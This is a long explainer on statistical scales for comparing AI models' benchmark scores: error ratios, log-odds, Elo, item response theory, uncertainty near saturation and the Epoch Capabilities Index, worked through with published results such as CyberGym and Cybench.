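The value of k matters for error ratios, because halving the failure rate throughout a task multiplies the 50% horizon by 2^(1/k). The horizon doubles when k is 1, but grows by a factor of about 3.2 when k is 0.6 and about 1.4 when k is 2. The data don't determine the shape of the curve, however. Ord notes that two curves fit about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

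### When errors vary, cluster or get corrected

A falling curve of this kind doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The overall success rate is then 75% on 10-minute tasks, 62% on 20-minute tasks and 52% on 40-minute tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 75% at 10 minutes would give 56% at 20 minutes and 31% at 40. The overall success rate falls more slowly because agents have already failed most of the hard tasks, even though each task has a constant failure rate. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates plotted against task length can't rule it out.

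Zhao also tested whether a step is as hard in a short task as in a long one. The model Qwen3-8B had to carry out a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. When the task was 24 steps long, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps came first in a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. Most of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, dropped 31.5 points on the first 48 steps when Zhao doubled its task from 48 steps to 96. Accuracy per step measured on short tasks can therefore overestimate accuracy per step on long ones.

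Sinha and colleagues found another reason accuracy per step changes. They rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers to include a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models did better with long records but not with mistakes in them. The mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

A different objection is that errors cluster at a few important decisions. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) depend on distant context, and that most serious errors happen at those tokens. They base this on a combination of other researchers' findings and haven't fitted their model to a benchmark.

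Concentrating the risk in a few steps changes little by itself. If 20 steps out of 1,000 each have a 1% chance of failing and the rest never fail, the task succeeds 82% of the time. Spreading the same risk evenly over all 1,000 steps also gives 82%. The objection matters if the number of important decisions grows more slowly than the task. A 4,000-step task with only 40 such decisions succeeds 67% of the time, against 45% if the risk had grown in proportion to the number of steps. If the number of decisions grows with the square root of the length, as it does here, halving the error rate per decision quadruples the length of task a model can finish at the same success rate.

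Error correction can have a much larger effect. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to make all 1,048,575 moves needed to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. For each move, their system kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

If the votes are independent and there is only one tempting wrong answer, requiring a winning margin of k votes raises the odds of a correct move to the power k, which multiplies the log-odds by k. At 99% accuracy per vote the odds are 99, and a three-vote margin raises them to 99³, or about 970,000. The length of the chain that the system finishes half the time grows from 69 steps to more than 670,000. With that margin, going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per vote multiplies the length by about eight, compared with two without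 voting.

Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. They reduced the number of these steps by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted. Sinha and colleagues got only marginal improvements from majority voting on their addition task.

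The doubling rule is therefore a starting point, and a claim that a model can finish longer tasks needs a test on longer tasks. The ability to recover from mistakes also needs its own test, because Schweim and Ahmad (2026) found in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that it was only partly correlated with the length of task chain that models could handle.

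### Log-odds: treating success and failure alike

Log-odds avoid the choice between counting failures and counting successes. Swapping accuracy and error rate changes the sign of the log-odds but not their size, so a rise from 10% to 20% and a rise from 80% to 90% are both gains of 0.81. The gain has two parts:

log-odds gain = ln(new accuracy ÷ old accuracy) + ln(old error rate ÷ new error rate)

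Near the ceiling, the first part is small, at most 0.11 for a model that starts at 90% and 0.02 for one that starts at 98%, so the gain is almost exactly the logarithm of the factor by which errors fell. Raising e to minus the gain gives the approximate error ratio. For a gain of 0.70, e^(−0.70) is about 0.50, so errors roughly halved. Near zero accuracy, the first part dominates, and a rise from 1% to 2% is also a gain of 0.70 because successes doubled.

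Log-odds are useful for comparing gains that start from very different levels. An error ratio barely changes when a model's success rate rises from 1% to 2%, because failures fall by only about 1%, and a ratio of successes barely changes when the rate rises from 98% to 99%. In log-odds, the two gains are equal. Whether they should count equally depends on the purpose. A business could use a model that succeeds 99% of the time but probably not one that succeeds 2% of the time.

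Log-odds have no everyday unit, and readers can easily mistake odds for probabilities. When accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, the odds of a correct answer more than double, from 9 to 19, but the model is not twice as likely to be right.

The log-odds scale also stretches without limit near 0% and 100%, so a few failures can decide a comparison. Zhao tested whether lengthening a task lowers accuracy more when each step depends on the one before. Doubling the length cut accuracy on the first 24 steps by 9.5 points for dependent steps and by 3.6 points for independent ones. In log-odds, however, the drop was larger for the independent steps. They had started at 99.9%, about one failure in 800 runs, where even a small fall in accuracy is a large fall in log-odds. Zhao called the comparison inconclusive.

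### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players, are log-odds in another unit. If we ignore draws, a player who leads by D points has odds of winning of 10^(D÷400) to 1, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points.

Lewis explains that we can turn any benchmark score into a rating of this kind by treating the benchmark as an opponent and each correct answer as a win. Going from 50% to 60% is then worth 70 points, going from 90% to 95% is worth 130, and going from 98% to 99% is worth 122.

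A chess rating measures almost exactly what players care about, winning, but a benchmark is only a proxy for the ability we want to measure. In the earlier maths-test example, scores of 6 and 4 out of 10 give odds that differ by a factor of 2.25, which is no better a measure of relative skill than the 50% difference in marks.

Some leaderboards calculate similar ratings from users' votes between two models' answers. A 100-point lead there means users prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 64% of the time. That lead isn't comparable with a 100-point gain against a benchmark, because the opponents and the meaning of a win differ.

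### Averages over easy and hard items

The log-odds of an overall score can greatly understate a model's improvement, because averaging scores before converting them to log-odds gives a different result from averaging each item's log-odds. Suppose half the items on a test are 3 logits (units of log-odds) easier than a model's level and half are 3 logits harder, so the model scores 50%. A new model that gains 1 logit on every item scores about 55%, and the log-odds of the overall score rise by only about 0.2 logits.

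| Items | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 95.3% | 98.2% | 1 |
| Hard half | 4.7% | 11.9% | 1 |
| Whole test | 50.0% | 55.1% | 0.2 |

Overall accuracy rises by about 5 points, or only 0.2 logits. A gain of 1 logit would have raised accuracy from 50% to 73% if every item had been at the model's level, but no item on this test is. The old model already passes nearly all the easy items and rarely passes the hard ones.

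The same thing can happen near a ceiling. Suppose a model is certain to pass 980 items out of 1,000 and has a 4.7% chance on each of the other 20. Its accuracy is about 98.1%. A gain of 1 logit on the 20 hard items raises their expected passes from about 1 to 2.4. Errors fall by less than 8%, and the overall log-odds rise by 0.08. If all 1,000 items had been equally difficult, the same gain would have cut errors by more than 60%.

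We can find the real gain from item-by-item results. On 1,000 items like those in the table, we would expect about 80 that only the new model passes and about 29 that only the old one passes. The natural logarithm of their ratio, about 2.7, is 1, the true gain in logits. This works for any mix of difficulties if the new model gains the same number of logits on every item and luck on each item is independent for the two models. Real models improve more in some subjects than in others, so the result is an estimate.

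Averaging error ratios across benchmarks can also make each of two models look worse than the other. If errors halve on one benchmark and double on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their ordinary average is 1.25, which suggests the new model is worse. But if we swap the models, the average is still 1.25, so the old model looks worse too. The logarithms of the two ratios are −0.69 and 0.69, which average to zero, or no change. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, note that medical researchers typically analyse ratios on a logarithmic scale.

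### Uncertainty when few errors remain

As a model approaches the ceiling, the standard error of its accuracy shrinks but the standard error of its log-odds grows. The second depends mainly on the number of wrong answers:

standard error of log-odds = √(1 ÷ right answers + 1 ÷ wrong answers)

The table shows both for a test of 1,000 items. Dividing and multiplying the odds by the factor in the last column gives an approximate 95% range.

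| Wrong answers | Standard error of accuracy (points) | Standard error of log-odds | 95% range for the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.11 | ÷ or × 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.23 | ÷ or × 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.45 | ÷ or × 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | ÷ or × 7.1 |

Near the ceiling, the standard error of the log error ratio is about √(1 ÷ old errors + 1 ÷ new errors) if the two models answered different questions. Suppose the old model makes 20 errors on 1,000 items and the new model makes 10 on a different 1,000. The error ratio is 0.5, but its 95% range runs from about 0.23 to 1.07, so errors may have fallen by about three quarters or risen slightly.

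The old model has to make at least 24 errors for this method to establish that errors have halved. That takes about 1,200 items if the old model's accuracy is 98%, and about 4,800 if it is 99.5%.

Giving both models the same items helps narrow the range. Suppose the new model passes 12 of the 20 items that the old one failed, but fails 2 that the old one passed. The standard error is then √(disagreements ÷ (old errors × new errors)), or √(14 ÷ 200), and the range is 0.30 to 0.84.

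These formulas are unreliable for small tests and small numbers of errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test results with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual "95%" error bars contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, some error bars extended past 100% and others had zero width.

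Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single score. One is the Wilson interval, a standard formula included in statistical software. The other assumes at first that every accuracy is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the test results. This gives a Beta distribution for the model's accuracy, whose two parameters are the number of right answers plus one and the number of wrong answers plus one.

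The Beta method also works for ratios. An analyst can draw a few thousand random accuracies from each model's distribution, calculate the odds ratio or error ratio for each pair of draws, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

### When a model makes no errors

Two of the three scales do not work for a perfect score. The error ratio is zero, so it seems that the model will never fail, and the log-odds are infinite. The usual standard error is also zero, which makes the result look completely certain.

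Some analysts avoid infinite log-odds by adding a small number to the counts of right and wrong answers, but the result then depends on the number they add. For a model that gets all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond right, adding a half to each count gives log-odds of 5.98, and adding one gives 5.29. The difference is about as large as the gain from halving the errors.

For a perfect score, it is better to report the number of questions and an upper limit on the error rate. With no errors on n questions, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84), or a little under 4 ÷ n. A perfect score on 20 questions is therefore consistent with an accuracy as low as 84%. With 198 questions, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.9%, which corresponds to a lower limit of about 3.9 on the log-odds of a correct answer.

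A comparison between two models also needs a range. If the previous model missed 6 of the 198 questions and the new one missed none, the Beta method gives an error ratio between almost zero and about 0.7. A report can fairly say that errors fell from 6 to 0 on 198 questions, a cut of at least 30%, but not that the new model has eliminated errors.

The limit matters most for chains of steps. At an error rate of 1.9% per step, a model would complete a chain of about 36 steps only half the time, so even 198 correct answers out of 198 aren't enough to show that it can complete longer chains that often. To show that it can complete 1,000 steps half the time, testers would need about 5,500 answers without an error.

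## Estimating ability with item response theory

Once a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, we learn more about its ability from a few harder questions than from thousands more easy ones, and item response theory (IRT) lets us calculate how much more.

### One, two or three parameters

The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, has one number for each AI model and one for each item:

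P = σ(θ − b)

Here P is the probability that the AI model passes the item, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which converts log-odds into a probability. Ability minus difficulty is therefore the log-odds of a pass. A model has a 50% chance of passing an item whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance if the item is 1 logit easier and a 95% chance if it is 3 logits easier.

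The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

If an item's discrimination, *a*, is 2 instead of 1, a model's chance of passing it rises from 73% to 88% when the item is 1 logit below the model's ability, and falls from 27% to 12% when it is 1 logit above. An item whose *a* is near zero hardly separates strong models from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* found that many such items had the wrong official answer.

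The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

On a four-option question, the guessing floor c might be 0.25. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty then has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, halfway between 25% and 100%.

All three curves rise to 100%, so none of them accounts for faulty items, and a broken question that every model fails looks the same as an extremely hard one.

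### Estimating ability from five answers

Suppose five items have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, all with a discrimination of 1. A model passes the first four and fails the hardest. To estimate its ability, θ, we calculate how probable these five answers would be at different values of θ.

If θ were 2, the chances of passing the first four items would be 98%, 95%, 88% and 73%, and the chance of failing the last would be 50%. Multiplying these five probabilities gives 0.30, the likelihood of θ = 2.

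| Ability tried | Likelihood of the five answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.11 |

The likelihood peaks at an ability of about 1.93 logits, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate. At that ability, the model's chances of passing each of the five items add up to four, the number it passed. The estimate is very rough, since its standard error is about 1.3 logits.

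In the one-parameter model, passing any four of these five items gives the same ability estimate. The two-parameter model weights each pass by the item's discrimination. If the hardest item had a discrimination of 2, an AI model that failed only that item would get an estimate of 1.60, and one that failed only the easiest item would get 2.35, although both would have an accuracy of 80%.

When two models answer the same items, the difficulty of the ones they pass doesn't affect their ability estimates beyond this weighting. Difficulty does matter when they answer different items. If a second model also passed four out of five, but each item was 3 logits harder, its estimate would be 3 logits higher.

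This calculation requires known item parameters, which analysts estimate from the answers of many other models. The predictions depend on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change them. Analysts therefore set the scale's zero point by convention.

### How much each item tells us

The information in an item measures how much it helps to determine a model's ability. In the two-parameter model it is:

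information = a² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the model's chance of passing the item. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the information summed over all items. The table assumes a discrimination of 1.

| Chance of passing each item | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.5 logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 25 |
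| 95% | 0.0475 | 84 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 400 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | about 4,000 |

If a model has a 98% chance of answering each of 198 questions correctly, the standard error of its ability estimate is 0.51. With 20 questions that it has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the standard error is 0.45. A small group of hard questions can therefore separate the best models even if the average score is close to 100%.

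Guessing reduces the information an item provides about a model's ability, because some passes are luck. On a four-option item whose difficulty matches the model's ability, the information falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

The method stops helping when no hard items remain. If a model passes all five items in the example, the likelihood is 0.60 at an ability of 3, 0.93 at 5 and 0.9995 at 10. The likelihood keeps rising as ability increases, so a perfect score has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate of ability.

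The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption made before seeing the answers about which abilities are plausible. If we assume that abilities follow a bell curve centred on zero, the estimate for a perfect score is about 1.4 with a standard deviation of 1 and about 2.6 with a standard deviation of 2. The estimate is finite, but it depends heavily on the prior.

### Choosing the next question

The information formula also offers a way to shorten tests. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* describes an adaptive test that starts with an estimate of a model's ability, picks the most informative item at that level, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats until it reaches a set number of items. The items soon become easier for weak models and harder for strong ones.

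The researchers tested the method on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They took between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six language models and ran them on six benchmarks, including MMLU. They estimated the item parameters from the results of 102 other models on a public leaderboard.

The adaptive test predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method that used 10 items per benchmark. Its scores also tracked training more closely, with a correlation between checkpoint order and score of 0.76 instead of 0.48. On MMLU, the adaptive test predicted ranks better than a random sample fifty times as large.

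The improvement in ranking was much smaller against stronger methods. With 143 items per benchmark, the average error fell only from 8.7 places to 8.6, although the scores fluctuated far less from one checkpoint to the next. The researchers attribute the better rankings mainly to ability estimates and the steadier scores to the choice of items.

These results come from models in training, not from the strongest finished models on a nearly solved test. Fitting to 102 open models gives little evidence of how hard an item is if all of them fail it. An adaptive test for a much stronger model therefore first needs answers from other strong models.

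### When every answer is right

Models that pass every item may still solve the items in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tests whether transcripts of correct solutions reveal which model is stronger.

The researchers simulated saturation with real benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all passed it. They used IRT to estimate each new model's ability on the remaining, harder items, then tried to predict that estimate using only correct transcripts from the saturated items.

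The best method used an AI judge to compare pairs of transcripts, then calibrated its verdicts on older models of known ability. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, about 5.3 times smaller than the baseline's. Its typical error was about 0.5 on the ability scale, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. Scoring transcripts one at a time, measuring features such as length, and using numerical summaries of the text didn't significantly beat the baseline.

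However, the baseline was easy to beat because it assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones. New models are usually stronger, so a baseline that added the typical half-yearly gain would have been a harder test.

The method was also unreliable in earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which solved problems in a new way.

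Removing the models' reasoning from the transcripts made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. This limits the method's use on closed models, because their developers often withhold the reasoning. For now, transcripts seem more useful for detecting that two models with perfect scores differ than for measuring how much they differ.

### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

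IRT assumes that one number captures a model's ability and that, given that number, the model's chance of passing one item doesn't depend on whether it passed another. In the one- and two-parameter versions of IRT, a model with higher ability must have a higher chance of passing each item.

*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested these assumptions on 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Its statistical model extends the one-parameter version by giving each AI model and each item a position on a two-dimensional map. The closer an AI model is to an item, the more likely it is to answer that item correctly.

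Items with the same correct answer often ended up close together on the map. In one set of navigation questions, it separated the 145 whose answer was "No" from the 105 whose answer was "Yes". On another task, two versions of the same model answered 109 and 113 of the 250 questions correctly, but one led by about 30 percentage points when the correct option was A, and the other led by about 35 when it was C.

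Such preferences can affect rankings. Two models in the study differed by only 14 correct answers. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of answer preferences, the two models' ranks moved hundreds of places in opposite directions. The shifts were this large partly because the 1,348 models have closely spaced scores, so a small change in score can move a model many places. Answer preferences probably matter less near a ceiling, since a model that passes almost every item can't be underusing one of the options.

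IRT also treats difficulty and discrimination as properties of an item, so they should carry over when the item is translated. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) checked this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, using about 100 AI models on a maths test in 11 languages and a version of MMLU in seven. They measured agreement between languages on a scale from 0, for chance, to 1, for identical rankings of the items. On the maths test, agreement under the two-parameter IRT model was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Within each language, refitting the IRT model on separate halves of the AI models gave similar difficulty and discrimination values, so noise doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement between languages.

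Dhar and colleagues then kept the most informative half of the items and ranked a separate group of AI models on them. On the MMLU version, the correlation between this ranking and the ranking on the full test was 1.00 for the one-parameter model, 0.83 for the two-parameter model and 0.69 for the three-parameter model. The comparison favours the one-parameter model because the study ranked the AI models by accuracy, which counts every item equally, while the two more complex models give some items more weight than others. Even so, an analyst who reuses item parameters in another language has good reason to trust the difficulties more than the discriminations.

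### Treating a whole benchmark as one item

Item-by-item results are often unavailable, but developers publish overall scores for many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore treats each benchmark as a single item:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b works like discrimination. It is low if a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, because scores then rise gradually over a wide range of capability.

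The equation can be used to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A scores 70% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 90%. On a harder benchmark, B scores 30% and model C scores 60%. If both slopes are 1, B is 1.35 logits ahead of A, and C is 1.25 ahead of B, so C leads A by 2.60. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs many models with results on several benchmarks.

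The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The fitting procedure started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on extreme values helped keep the estimates stable.

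The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero or unit, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The researchers fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. A score of 2.65 means little by itself, so the researchers suggest comparing gains with familiar ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The researchers also convert capabilities into time horizons.

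The curve is flat near zero as well as near saturation, and most models score near zero on the newest benchmarks. The researchers think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results can shift the scores of the other models. Anthropic calculates its own version that adds internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

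The number of ECI points that a gain in accuracy represents depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

We convert a gain on one benchmark into index points by dividing the log-odds gain by the benchmark's slope. A rise from 95% to 98% adds 0.95 to the log-odds, which is about 12 ECI points on WeirdML and 4.5 on ARC-AGI. Log-odds gains on different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, even without noise. The index combines evidence from all of a model's benchmarks, so a gain on one of them will usually raise the model's index score by less than this conversion gives.

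On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI published a new way of calculating the index. The new method replaces the single best estimate for each model with a range of plausible values (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The published score is the average of that range, reported with a 90% interval. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, which excludes models with only very high or very low results.

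Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but it lets Epoch AI state how likely one model is to be better than another. GPT-6 Astra is 72% likely to be more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% likely to be more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. On 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record with a score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169.

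Scores near the ceiling still give an imprecise estimate of a model's position on the index. In a simple model from the blog post *a benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4, more than five times the uncertainty.

That factor of five assumes that benchmark scores are equally noisy at 50% and at 95%. Epoch AI instead assumes that the noise shrinks as scores approach 100%, which would make the uncertainty at 95% only about 2.3 times as large as at 50%. This is true of random noise but not of errors caused by faulty questions.

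Perfect scores need special treatment here as well, because the statistical distribution in Epoch AI's new method can't produce exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI therefore changes a score of 100% to 99.9% before the calculation. The choice of cut-off affects the result, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The log-odds of 99.9% are 6.9, but those of 99.99% are 9.2. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, that difference corresponds to about 11 index points, even though the model's answers are the same.

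### An S-curve or a straight line?

The logistic function is also an assumption, since it is only one possible link function, the curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tries a clipped straight line, which rises with capability until the score reaches 100% and then stays flat. This line fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve.

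The two curves can fit equally well and still give different sizes for the same gain. The table shows how much capability each gain in accuracy represents if both curves have a slope parameter of 1 and are equally steep at 50% accuracy.

| Accuracy | Capability gain on the logistic curve | Capability gain on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.75 | 0.20 |
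| 98% to 99% | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The logistic curve measures gains on a single benchmark in log-odds, while the straight line measures them in percentage points. Going from 98% to 99% is a larger gain than going from 50% to 60% in log-odds, but only a tenth of the size in percentage points. Anyone using an ability model therefore still has to choose between the two scales when choosing the link function.

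Benchmark data are too noisy to show easily whether a logistic curve or a clipped line fits better. With a suitable slope, a clipped line stays within about 8 percentage points of the logistic curve everywhere. The prior in Epoch AI's Bayesian model is that a typical benchmark score has noise of around 10 points in the middle of the range.

The choice of curve makes little difference when models have middling scores on some of their benchmarks. For a rise from 20% to 80%, the two curves in the table give capability gains within about 15% of each other. The safest estimate of the gap between two models therefore comes from benchmarks on which both score in that range. If most of the scores are above 95%, the order of the models may be right, but the size of the gap depends on the curve.

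### When one number is not enough

A single capability scale implies that a stronger model should do better on every benchmark. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, several Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified but lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench. Noise may explain some of this, but the pattern suggests that developers focus on different skills.

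Such differences can change which model looks stronger. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses scores from before the Bayesian change. In those scores, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone. Epoch AI puts these subject scores on the same scale as the general index, so a maths score of 160 means a model does as well on maths as a typical model with a general score of 160.

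Multidimensional IRT goes further and gives each model several abilities. With two, the formula becomes:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

The weights a₁ and a₂ show how much an item depends on each ability, and d sets how hard it is overall. Suppose both weights are 1 and d is 2. A specialist with abilities of 3 and 0 has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and so does an all-rounder with 1.5 in each, because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other.

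That is unrealistic for tasks that require both skills at once. An alternative is to multiply the chances of success on the two parts. If both parts have a difficulty of 0, the specialist succeeds 48% of the time and the all-rounder 67%.

Estimating more abilities requires more data. The 179 models in the Rosetta Stone dataset have an average of 7.4 scores each, so a version with four abilities would have fewer than two scores per ability for each model. The axes can also be hard to interpret. Rotating the map that Luo and colleagues use leaves every prediction unchanged, so its axes have no fixed meaning.

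Estimating more than one ability doesn't always improve the results. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* reports that a separate one-ability model for each benchmark did better than either multidimensional models or a single ability shared across all six benchmarks. For a claim about coding or mathematics, a separate index for that subject is often a workable compromise if it includes enough benchmarks on which AI models still fail some tasks.

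## Published results worked through on every scale

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Mythos Preview led by 16 percentage points on CyberGym, but both models scored 100% on Cybench.

The table below shows both results alongside four others from three more tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, includes a browser-hacking test. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is a leaderboard for the science questions discussed earlier. The last two rows come from a set of easy questions that Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues introduced in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). Where both models have an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score, the table uses Mantell and Stewart's October figures.

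| Test and models | Scores | Points | Error ratio | Log-odds gain | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview | 67% to 83% | 16 (13 to 19) | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.59) | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.05) | – |
| Cybench: the same two models | 100% to 100% | 0 | undefined | undefined | – |
| Firefox 147: Claude Mythos 5 to Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.4% to 98.0% | 9.6 (5 to 14) | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.44) | 1.86 (0.9 to 2.8) | – |
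| GPQA Diamond: Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6 Astra | 95.3% to 96.3% | 1.0 (−3 to 5) | 0.79 (0.3 to 2.0) | 0.25 (−0.7 to 1.2) | 157 to 169 |
| Humanity's First Exam, one try: Claude Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 91.2% to 97.8% | 6.6 (4 to 10) | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.53) | 1.46 (0.7 to 2.2) | – |
| Humanity's First Exam, right every time: the same two models | 63.0% to 92.4% | 29.4 (21 to 38) | 0.21 (0.11 to 0.37) | 1.97 (1.3 to 2.7) | – |

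The brackets show approximate 95% ranges, calculated as if the two scores in each row were independent. A paired comparison would usually give narrower ranges.

### CyberGym: a large gain on every scale

Each CyberGym task describes a weakness that people have already found in a piece of open-source software, and the AI model has to reproduce it. The benchmark has 1,507 tasks, and Anthropic ran each one once. The figures in the first row of the table come from four steps:

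1. Opus 4.6 passed about 1,010 tasks (67%) and Mythos Preview about 1,251 (83%). The gain is 16 points, or 241 tasks.
2. Failures fell from about 497 to about 256. Dividing the second number by the first gives an error ratio of 0.52, so Mythos Preview failed 48% fewer tasks.
3. The odds of success rose from 2.03 (67 ÷ 33) to 4.88 (83 ÷ 17). That is a factor of 2.4, and its natural logarithm is 0.88.
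4. The standard errors of the two scores are 1.2 and 1.0 points, which combine to about 1.6 points for the gap. Two standard errors either side gives a range of 13 to 19 points.

The standard error of the log error ratio needs a small correction here because the scores are far from the ceiling. The corrected standard error is √(1 ÷ 497 + 1 ÷ 256 − 2 ÷ 1,507), or 0.068. Without the last term, it would be 0.077 and the range would be slightly too wide.

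Anthropic gives the scores to two decimal places, so 0.67 could stand for anything from 0.665 to 0.675. Because of rounding alone, the cut in failures could be anywhere from 46% to 51%, so a news story should be no more precise than "about half."

A reporter could therefore write, "When asked to reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6." The data don't support "Mythos Preview is twice as good at hacking". The odds of success more than doubled, but successes rose by only 24%, and neither figure measures skill. Each task also included a description of the flaw, so the result doesn't measure how many unknown flaws either model would find.

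Opus 4.6 had also gained 16 points over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.51. The two gains are equal in points, but the later one cut failures by more (48% compared with 33%) and added more to the log-odds (0.88 compared with 0.67). The later gain can accurately be described as either "another 16-point gain" or "a bigger cut in failures than last time".

### Cybench: two scales break

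Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 of them, ten times each, and it succeeded in all 350 attempts. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cybersecurity results, Opus 4.6 had also scored 1.00, up from 0.89 for Opus 4.5.

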